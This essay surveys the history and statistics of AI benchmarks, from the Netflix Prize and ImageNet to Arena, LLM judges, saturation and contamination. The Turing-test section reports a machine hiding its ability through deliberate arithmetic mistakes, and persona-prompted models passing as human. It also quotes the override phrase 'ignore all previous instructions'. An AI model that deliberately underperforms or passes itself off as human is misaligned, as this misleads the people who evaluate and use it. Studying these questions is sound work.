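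Over nearly three years, 5,169 teams made 44,014 submissions to Netflix's contest. The contest established the reputation of matrix factorisation, which gives each subscriber and each film a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by combining the two lists. Researchers had proposed it for films by 1998, but nobody had shown that it beat the usual method, which based predictions on the ratings of subscribers with similar tastes. The contest also showed a danger of public data when Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified some subscribers by matching their ratings with public reviews on another site. After lawsuits and a government inquiry, Netflix cancelled its plans for a second contest.

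### ImageNet in 2012

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that about 49,000 online workers labelled over several years. Its annual competition ran from 2010 to 2017. The main task was to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with about 1.3 million labelled images available for training. Of these categories, 118 were breeds of dog and only three were kinds of people (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). An entry could give five labels for each photograph, and its answer counted as correct if the right label was among them.

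In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the best rival entry. Koch and Peterson note that its design closely resembled a network LeCun built in 1989. AlexNet was far larger, with 60 million adjustable numbers compared with about 10,000 in LeCun's network, and graphics cards made it possible to train. Neural networks had been out of fashion for years, but after 2012 they quickly became the main method in the field.

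### How precise is a test score?

Rearranged for *n* test items and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality from the previous section gives a margin of error of

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 items, this is about 1.4 percentage points. With 150 items, the size of the UCI iris dataset, it is 11 points. The inequality requires independent draws. DARPA's first test items were not independent, because the Bureau took the first 25 sentences on many of the speakers' tapes, and people tend to read more carefully at the start of a session.

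A benchmark has to score many systems. If *k* people each submit one, the chance that at least one score is badly wrong is at most *k* times the chance for a single system, so the margin grows to

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 items, this is about 2.3 points for 1,000 systems and only 3.0 for a million. One public test set can therefore serve a whole field, as long as everyone chooses their systems before seeing any scores.

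AlexNet's lead of nearly 11 points was far too large to be luck, since the competition had 100,000 test images and a margin of error of less than half a point. At the top of the MNIST leaderboard, error rates of 0.7% and 0.8% mean 70 and 80 misread digits out of 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality overstates the margin of error at such low rates, but a more precise calculation still gives nearly 0.2 points for each score, so those two scores alone do not establish which system was better.

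### What happens when people reuse a test

In practice, researchers test a system, look at its score, change it and test it again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *The Reusable Holdout* that the usual guarantees assume researchers fixed their procedure before examining the data.

An artificial example shows how repeated submissions can raise a test score without any gain in knowledge. A test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant who knows none of the answers submits 1,000 sheets of random guesses. Each sheet scores close to 50%. Whenever a sheet scores below 50%, the contestant reverses every answer on it, which brings the average score on this test to about 50.4%. The contestant then answers each question by a majority vote of the 1,000 sheets. The combined sheet scores about 60% on the test but would still score 50% on new questions.

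The 2.3-point margin holds for the 1,000 random sheets because the contestant chose them without using any scores. It doesn't hold for the final sheet, which depended on whether each random sheet scored above or below 50%. Those results could have led to any of 2<sup>1000</sup> final sheets. Using that number as *k* in the formula gives a margin of about 19 points, which would make most comparisons useless.

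Statisticians had long warned about this. Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who had worked on Highleyman's characters, cautioned in their 1973 textbook against "training on the testing data". A later textbook advised researchers to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end. Most people who used benchmarks ignored this advice. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and each may have involved many more unpublished trials.

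Some researchers looked for ways to make reusing test data safe. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a method that lets people consult the test data only through a differentially private algorithm, meaning that no single test item has much influence on the answer. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by some margin. Anyone whose system falls short sees the old record again, so the contestant with the random sheets would learn very little.

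### New tests for old systems

By 2019 researchers had reused the most popular test sets for years and could check how much damage this had done. Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and tested many existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Barocas and colleagues equate the loss with about five years of progress.

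The pattern of losses does not fit the damage from reuse that the textbooks had predicted. Reuse should have hurt the newest models most, because their builders had had the longest time to learn from the old scores, but those models did not lose the most. Models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, with the results close to a straight line, and on CIFAR-10 the best models lost the least. Barocas and colleagues conclude that the new images came from a slightly different distribution despite all the care taken. So if every laboratory had collected its own test images, nobody could have compared the results.

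Several of the same researchers then studied more than 100 machine learning contests on the website Kaggle. Kaggle, like Netflix, uses one set of hidden data for the public leaderboard and another for the final ranking, so a large gap between a team's two scores would suggest that the team had adapted its model to the leaderboard data. The researchers found little sign of this and concluded that substantial overfitting of this kind is unlikely in ordinary work. A reconstruction of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a reading test, gave the same result.

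One possible reason reuse did so little harm is that competing models resemble one another. If 1,000 models make nearly the same mistakes, a lucky score is much less likely than with 1,000 unrelated ones. Another reason, suggested by Barocas and colleagues, is that researchers usually publish only when they clearly beat the record, so the field behaves a little as if it used the Ladder. Both explanations apply to people who are trying to build better systems, but neither effect would stop someone who set out to exploit the test, as the contestant in the example did.

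ImageNot is a stricter test. It is a dataset of noisy web images, designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When the main network designs of the ImageNet years were trained on it from scratch, they ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

### Rankings rather than scores

Moritz Hardt concludes from these results that the ranking of models largely carries over from one dataset to another, but their accuracies do not, even when the datasets are similar. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay announcing Hardt's book of the same title (2025), therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". On this view, the claim that a model is "more accurate than last year's model" has a good chance of holding on other datasets, whereas "95% accurate at image classification" is nearly meaningless without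 the name of the test.

Hardt helped run both the Kaggle and ImageNot studies, so the thesis and much of the evidence for it come from the same circle of researchers. The evidence is still strong for image classification, where three kinds of checks gave consistent results: new images collected by the same procedure, other existing datasets, and a dataset designed to be different.

Model rankings do not always carry over from one dataset to another. In the 1990s, support vector machines, a method with attractive mathematical guarantees, matched neural networks on a small, easy dataset of handwritten digits, which was one reason people lost interest in neural networks. But neural networks were clearly better on ImageNet, which is larger and harder. ImageNot is the same size as ImageNet, so comparing the two cannot show how much size matters. Rankings are also doubtful when scores are close.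 Barocas and colleagues cite a 2021 paper arguing that many claimed records in vision and language do not survive proper statistical tests.

Hardt extends the thesis to current language models only with conditions, because they may have trained on material close to the test and because rankings that combine many tasks are less stable. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken but not beyond repair.

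### Did one measure narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson accept that AI progressed fastest after it adopted benchmarks, and largely because of them. They object that researchers stopped trying other approaches. If researchers need a record score to impress reviewers, their safest plan is to slightly improve the current best system. Since 2012 that has meant training a larger neural network on more data. Koch and Peterson call the outcome an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop.

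Part of their evidence is a count of publications from 1993 to 2018. Work on neural networks grew very rapidly from 2013, while work on other methods stayed roughly level and so became a smaller share of the field. They also say that tables of accuracy have largely replaced the learning curves that early machine learning papers often plotted. A learning curve shows how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so a method could earn credit for learning from little data. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the critical literature, takes up the argument and adds drawbacks that an accuracy score leaves out, such as energy use and privacy violations.

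Defenders of benchmarks reply that neural networks were once a neglected alternative themselves. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and says it took striking results on a test everybody understood to change people's minds. He thinks that without ImageNet the change might have come many years later or not at all. Hidden Markov models had a similar history in speech recognition, as did matrix factorisation on a smaller scale. In each case, researchers had disputed or overlooked a method until its results on a shared test persuaded them. Shared tests also exposed methods that had looked good only on examples their inventors had picked.

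Koch and Peterson's history also suggests that benchmarks alone were not enough to produce a monoculture. During the 1990s and 2000s, researchers competed on shared datasets but still worked on decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks. The field narrowed when one method, deep learning, began to improve reliably with more computing power and a few companies could pay for that power. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a preprint that develops the same argument, describes benchmarks and deep learning as reinforcing each other. Nobody can say what researchers would have discovered if they had judged their work differently.

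The reply is weaker when the neglected method has merits other than accuracy. A benchmark result can persuade sceptics only about the property being measured, so a test of accuracy alone gives a method no credit for being easier to understand or taking fewer resources to train. This limit comes from the choice of metric, and the common task framework would work just as well with one that also counted training examples or electricity.

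## What do human judges and contests between systems show?

A benchmark needs an answer key. Before DARPA's software could count a system's mistakes, somebody had to write down what each speaker had said. Nobody can write such a key for a good conversation, or for most positions in chess. Evaluators who can only observe behaviour can instead ask people to judge the system, or have systems compete.

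### The imitation game

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing started from a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would choose wrongly as often if a machine took the man's part. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to be worth arguing about.

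People who run the test today usually leave out the man and woman. Instead, a person and a machine both try to convince the interrogator that they are human, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which one is the person.

The questions can be about almost anything. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem, and takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, giving an answer 100 too low. Turing remarked that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose. A machine better than people at something would therefore have to hide it.

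Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Hernández-Orallo considers the game a philosophical device that Turing used to answer objections to machine intelligence, and thinks later readers mistook it for a practical test.

The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest held from 1991 to 2019, put the Turing test into practice. At the first contest, three judges mistook a Shakespeare enthusiast for a computer, and one of them reasoned that no person could know so much about Shakespeare.

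In 2014 Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading organised a similar event at the Royal Society in London. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, convinced ten of 30 judges (33%) that it was human. The organisers announced that it had passed, since Turing's forecast implied that interrogators would be wrong at least 30% of the time. But Turing had offered that figure as a guess about progress, not as a pass mark. With only 30 judges, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 19% and 51%, and the character's age and nationality gave judges a reason to excuse poor English and gaps in knowledge. Hernández-Orallo saw no significant advance on earlier Loebner contests, or even on ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and called the publicity "preposterous".

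### The 2025 test

Large language models, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of writing, renewed interest in the test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the standard version with 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Interrogators held two text conversations side by side, one with another participant and one with an AI system. After at most five minutes, they chose which was the human. Each participant played eight games, four as interrogator, and 1,023 games remained after exclusions.

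Jones and Bergen gave two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, either a bare prompt or a persona prompt. The bare prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied some recent news. The persona prompt added a character, a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who used slang, usually answered in fewer than five words and did not pretend to know much. For comparison they included ELIZA and an older language model, GPT-4o, with the bare prompt. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human:

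| System | Undergraduates | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1, bare prompt | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, bare prompt | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, bare prompt | 17% | 25% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games overall and Llama won 56%. Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, the rate that guessing would produce. Interrogators who guessed every time would let any machine pass, so ELIZA served as a check. It won 23% of its games, so most interrogators must have been paying attention.

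The criterion is still lenient, because a small study may fail to detect a real difference. Llama's 45% among undergraduates comes from 108 games and has a margin of error of about 9 points, so its true rate could be as low as 36%. The result for GPT-4.5 is much stronger, since its rate was significantly above 50% in both groups. A perfect imitation would be judged human half the time, so interrogators evidently noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and the real participants and took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

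### What does passing establish?

Jones and Bergen say that the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly measure intelligence. Their interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When explaining their choices, interrogators most often cited a witness's writing style. A witness's lack of knowledge was one of the reasons that best predicted a correct choice, the opposite of what one would expect from a test of intelligence.

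Critics also object that a machine can only pass or fail the test. Once a system passes, a far more capable successor can only pass too. Win rates don't rank systems by ability either. GPT-4o can write working programs, but it did no better than ELIZA, which mostly turns the user's sentences into questions. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

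Another objection is that the test can be gamed. The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 42 points among undergraduates and 33 among Prolific participants without making the model any more intelligent. Jones and Bergen reply that it doesn't matter whether the prompt or the model deserves the credit, because a developer could train the model to behave that way all the time. They also think superficial tricks alone can't win this version of the test, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game.

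This reply works better against a clumsy trick than against a character who reveals very little. The median game had eight messages, and a witness who answers in a few words has few chances to make a mistake. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or tried an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few did so. Longer tests with practised interrogators might turn out differently. Philosophers object more generally that a machine could in principle pass by looking up stored replies.

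Defenders of the Turing test rightly point to its flexibility. An interrogator can follow up on a weak answer, whereas a fixed benchmark uses the same questions for every system, and those questions may have been in its training data. Passing the test also shows that ordinary people could not reliably tell a suitably prompted GPT-4.5 from a stranger in a five-minute chat, which matters for fraud and propaganda. In Jones and Bergen's data, people who knew more about language models or used chatbots daily were not consistently better at spotting them.

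Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* against pitting AI systems against people, because it leads developers to build replacements for people. They would rather measure how much more a person achieves with the system than without it. They draw on an earlier finding that making an AI more accurate on its own can make a human-AI team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the system will be wrong. Tests with human participants cost far more than a benchmark, so the researchers would use them mainly for systems close to release.

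### Elo ratings

In a contest between systems, the opponents set the standard. Chess players use a rating method that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a lead of 100 points, 10<sup>−0.25</sup> is about 0.56, so *E* is 1/1.56, or about 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Item response theory, a method for scoring examinations, uses a similar curve, with the difficulty of a question in place of the opponent's rating.

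After each game, the players' ratings change according to how far the result differed from the forecast:

$$\text{new rating} = \text{old rating} + K(S - E)$$

Here *S* is the actual score and *K* determines how much a rating can change after each game. If *K* is 20, a player with an expected score of 0.64 gains about 7 points for a win and loses about 13 for a defeat.

Elo's formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any forecast. A rating therefore has meaning only within a pool of players who have played each other or are linked through common opponents. Magnus Carlsen's 2882 is the highest official chess rating any person has reached. The best chess programs exceed 3,500 on their own lists, but they gained those points almost entirely against other programs. The programs are clearly stronger, but putting the difference between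 the two numbers into the formula would not give a trustworthy forecast of a match.

Rating each system with a single number also assumes that strength is transitive. If program A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all by the same margin, the three will have about the same rating after enough games. The formula then predicts an even match for every pair, even though one program in each pair usually wins.

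The general game playing competition, which began at Stanford University in 2005, tests programs on many games instead of one. Programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language shortly before play begins, so their programmers cannot build in knowledge of that game the way Deep Blue's team did for chess. The contest comes closer to measuring an ability, but its results still only compare programs with their opponents. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007, 2008 and 2012, but we cannot tell from the titles alone how much it had improved by 2012, or whether it played any of the games well. To find out, the organisers would have to match old versions against new ones and bring in opponents of known strength, such as people.

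One advantage of a contest over a fixed set of problems is that it becomes harder as the entrants improve, without anyone having to write new questions.

### From votes to ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, combines human judges with a contest between models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023. A visitor to the website types any request and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and only then sees the models' names. By June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

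The site at first used Elo's running updates. These suit chess players, whose strength changes, but a particular version of a model stays much the same. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that running updates never settle on a model's true rating, whereas a calculation that uses all the votes together does, if a true rating exists. Arena now makes such a calculation with the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same curve as Elo's formula. It chooses the ratings θ that make the recorded votes most probable. Ignoring ties, these are the ratings that maximise

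$$\sum_{\text{votes}} \log \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(\theta_{\text{winner}} - \theta_{\text{loser}})/400}}$$

If model A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, the calculation puts A about 100 points above B and 200 above C. It then predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C, even if voters have never compared the two directly.

The ratings measure which answers visitors prefer, but visitors may not know whether an answer is correct and can be swayed by its presentation. In 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, began to publish a second ranking that adjusts for the length of an answer and its use of headings, bold type and lists (LMSYS, 2024). Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for May 2026 reports two more biases, found in a new kind of comparison inserted into ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company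 whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena estimates the size of both effects and removes them from the ratings.

### The dispute over private testing

In April 2025 Meta submitted to Arena a version of Llama 4 customised to please human voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reprinted, Arena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena also added the publicly released version to its site.

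Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of two million votes on 243 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. The team found that a few companies had tested many unreleased variants on the site under false names and then published only the score of the one they chose to release. Meta had tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4 and Google had tested ten over three months, while no academic laboratory had tested any.

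Picking the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the variants are equally good, because the highest score is usually a lucky one. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

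Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. It also rejected an estimate that private testing could add 100 points to a score. That estimate came from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores themselves. Their paper is inconsistent, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for 20 variants in another. Arena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. It also said that any developer could test privately and that it had published its policy in March 2024.

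The scores of the identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points. By a rough calculation, if a company tested 27 identical models with margins of that size, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. By Elo's formula, a 20-point lead means winning 53% of votes instead of 50%, which few users would notice. But where scores are so close together, 20 points can move a model up several places on the leaderboard.

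Arena is right that new votes remove this kind of luck. They do not remove the advantage of choosing among variants that really differ, because the chosen one pleases the site's voters more. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but that is true only if Arena's voters want what other users want. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote that Arena's first response on social media skipped the question of cherry-picking, and that hiding the discarded scores deprives the public of useful information about how well each company is doing.

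Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, which developers can use for training. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a model as its judge, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. The objection is fair, but Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard results correlate very closely with Arena's own.

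### Arena in late 2026

Since September 2025, the leaderboard has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the votes were cast before the model's release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive. Arena also shows the range of ranks each model could have, given the margins of error. It lists retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked.

They had also asked Arena to publish every private score and to cap the number of variants tested at once, perhaps at three. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which sets out Arena's rules as of April, includes neither measure. Developers may still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during the test, though they cannot stop the test of a model that is already public.

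Arena has become a large business. ITHome's *AI Model Evaluation Platform Arena's Valuation Rises to $3.1 Billion* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Arena has sold detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies since September 2025. Some of its customers may therefore be companies whose models it ranks.

In June 2026 Arena began to rank agents, systems that carry out long jobs with tools such as a command line. For these rankings it dropped the vote between two answers. Instead, it assigns a model to each session at random and records things such as whether the user approved the result or complained, and whether the agent tried to use a tool that does not exist. Because the assignment is random, a difference in average results between models is not due to one of them getting easier jobs.

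The choice of what to record can still distort the ranking. One Arena measure gave credit when a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. In September 2026, Arena changed the measure to also give credit for getting things right the first time. In October, it began using a language model to decide whether a failed command was the agent's fault.

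### Models as judges

Language models can grade thousands of answers in the time a person takes to read a few, so researchers increasingly use them in place of human judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

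The same study measured several biases. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 only 24%. When they padded answers with repetitive lists that added no information, Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time and GPT-4 9%. GPT-4 also gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25 points higher, though the researchers had too little data to be sure that this was favouritism. These models are now obsolete, so the figures illustrate the kinds of bias rather than their present size. An evaluator can deal with the effect of order by asking twice with the answers swapped, but a judge's preference for its own answers is harder to remove.

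One remedy is to have people check a sample. Suppose that a judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. People mark 200 of them and accept 72%, where the judge accepted 78%. The judge was 6 points too generous on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 74%. In general, with *N* verdicts *f* from the judge and *n* human labels *y*,

$$\text{corrected estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

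The correction removes the bias on average, but its precision is limited by the human sample. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that if the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

A simple example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge misjudges 10% of the answers. At best, the judge catches every wrong answer and makes all its mistakes by rejecting right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it then accepts 800, all of them right, and rejects 200, half of them wrong. The variance of a single human label is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Once the evaluator knows the judge's verdict, the remaining variance averages 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Dividing 0.09 by 0.05 gives 1.8, so even with unlimited verdicts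 from the judge, 200 human labels give an estimate only as precise as 360 would without the judge. If the model's and the judge's error rates stay equal as they fall, the ratio approaches 2 but never exceeds it.

The limit does not apply when the judge is much better than the model. If the model is right 60% of the time and the judge errs on only 2% of answers, the same calculation shows that each human label used with the judge is worth more than twelve used without it. Judges therefore save the most human labelling on models that are already behind the leading ones. A developer with a new leading model still needs at least half as many human labels as it would without a judge.

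## Why do benchmarks stop being informative?

An answer key lets evaluators score a new model without asking anyone to judge its answers, but it doesn't stay useful forever. ImageNet gave researchers a stable way to rank models for nearly a decade, while SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, lasted only months. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the best models had gone from solving 23.3% of the test's 731 public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. Benchmarks lose their value because leading systems reach similar scores, models have seen the questions before, the scoring is faulty, and a ranking over many tasks can depend on which weak models are included.

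### Saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks for language models. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score anyone can expect on the test. If the best models all get about 30%, the benchmark may only be stagnant, since a better model could still pull ahead.

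The study's saturation index compares the best score, *s*<sub>1</sub>, with the fifth best, *s*<sub>5</sub>, on a test of *n* questions:

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right), \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

*S* is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error, *SE*, and close to 0 when it is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation.

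That share depends on an unusual choice in the formula. A standard error is normally the square root of the variance divided by *n*, the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues divided the variance by √*n* instead, so that a few enormous tests would not dominate. Suppose the best model gets 90% of 10,000 questions right and the fifth best gets 88%. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, so the two-point gap is clearly real. With √*n*, the standard error is 4.4 points and the index is 0.82, which counts as highly saturated. When the researchers tried *n* instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although their order barely changed. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturated benchmarks from stagnant ones. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure, and the comparisons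 between kinds of benchmark are more informative.

Older benchmarks seem more likely to be saturated. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference is not statistically significant by itself, but age remained one of the two most consistent predictors when the researchers considered all the factors together. The other was the number of questions, with larger tests less saturated. Part of that effect is automatic, because having more questions lowers the index even when the scores stay the same.

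Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age, but they also tended to be newer, so the effects of expert authorship and age are hard to separate. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice didn't help either.

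Even tests designed to be extremely hard have not stayed hard for long. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a test of the same name, made up of difficult questions from many academic fields, and reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the test with tools. The writer Benjamin Todd had predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September, as Todd acknowledged in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

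The next model can beat the current best score on FrontierMath by at most six points, however much better it is. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen a lot but have more room left to improve, so a large rise does not in itself mean that a benchmark is saturated.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. Developers train language models on text from the web, where people post benchmark questions, answers and discussions of both. Test items can also enter later, through the smaller datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds that a developer could include test items on purpose.

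The usual measurements during training do not reveal the problem. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that error on the training examples falls and benchmark accuracy rises, just as they would if the model had learned something useful.

Anyone with access to a model's training data can search it for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking first for identical passages, then for near-duplicates, and then for tasks with the same meaning in different words. The last step matters because a paraphrased question can give away the answer just as well as an exact copy. But most leading developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot run this search.

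Outsiders can instead test the model. Wohnig and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 filled in hidden answers to questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice examination, 57% of the time, far more often than chance. Evaluators can also use membership inference, which looks for signs that a model was trained on a particular text, or write new versions of the questions after the training data has been collected and see whether the score falls. A fall does not prove contamination, because the new questions may be harder, as happened when researchers remade ImageNet's test set.

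Training on questions similar to those in a test can also raise a model's score, even if the training data contained none of the test questions. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) distinguishes this from the leakage of individual items. Searching the training data for copies of test questions will not detect it. *Task Contamination* (2023) compared two models that other researchers had made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA. The training data for one of them, Vicuna, contained 33 examples of RTE, a task in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Vicuna scored 10.6% better than LLaMA on RTE, while Alpaca, whose data contained no examples of the task, scored 3.1% better. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that the 33 examples helped.

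### Giving every model the same practice

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) propose giving all models the same preparation, since nobody can remove what a model has already learned. They fine-tuned 61 models on the training examples for each of 24 benchmarks, then tested them on the separate test questions.

Kendall's τ measures how well two benchmarks agree. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 without the extra practice to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore probably came from unequal preparation.

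Having the evaluator tune every model before testing would also change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses a leaderboard as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Some developer can therefore always do better by training differently for the test. If the evaluator tunes every model first, there is exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and in it the leaderboard ranks the models by their underlying quality.

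Zhang and colleagues studied only models with up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. An evaluator cannot fine-tune a model whose developer keeps its weights secret unless the developer offers fine-tuning as a service. Many benchmarks also lack suitable training examples. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that MMLU's training examples mostly test reading comprehension, while its test questions cover general knowledge. For reasoning tasks, the choice of training set can change the results substantially. The paper proposes a form of reinforcement learning that needs no training set.

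Giving every model the same practice does not correct for contamination by actual test items either, because a model that has memorised the answers keeps its advantage over models that have only practised on similar questions. The method also measures how good a model could become after training for a task, which matters more to a company that plans to adapt the model than to someone who will use it as it is.

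### SWE-bench Verified

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. ImageNet's rankings stayed mostly reliable despite hard competition, but the researchers all trained on the same images. Developers of language models choose their own training data, so they can pick material that raises a particular score. In October 2026, the researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field has "a much clearer playbook" for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks.

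SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It came from SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 850 of these tasks from the web framework Django alone. In each task, the model receives a real report of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before the fix. The model's change is accepted if the project's tests for the fix succeed and the tests of existing functions still pass. The model never sees these tests.

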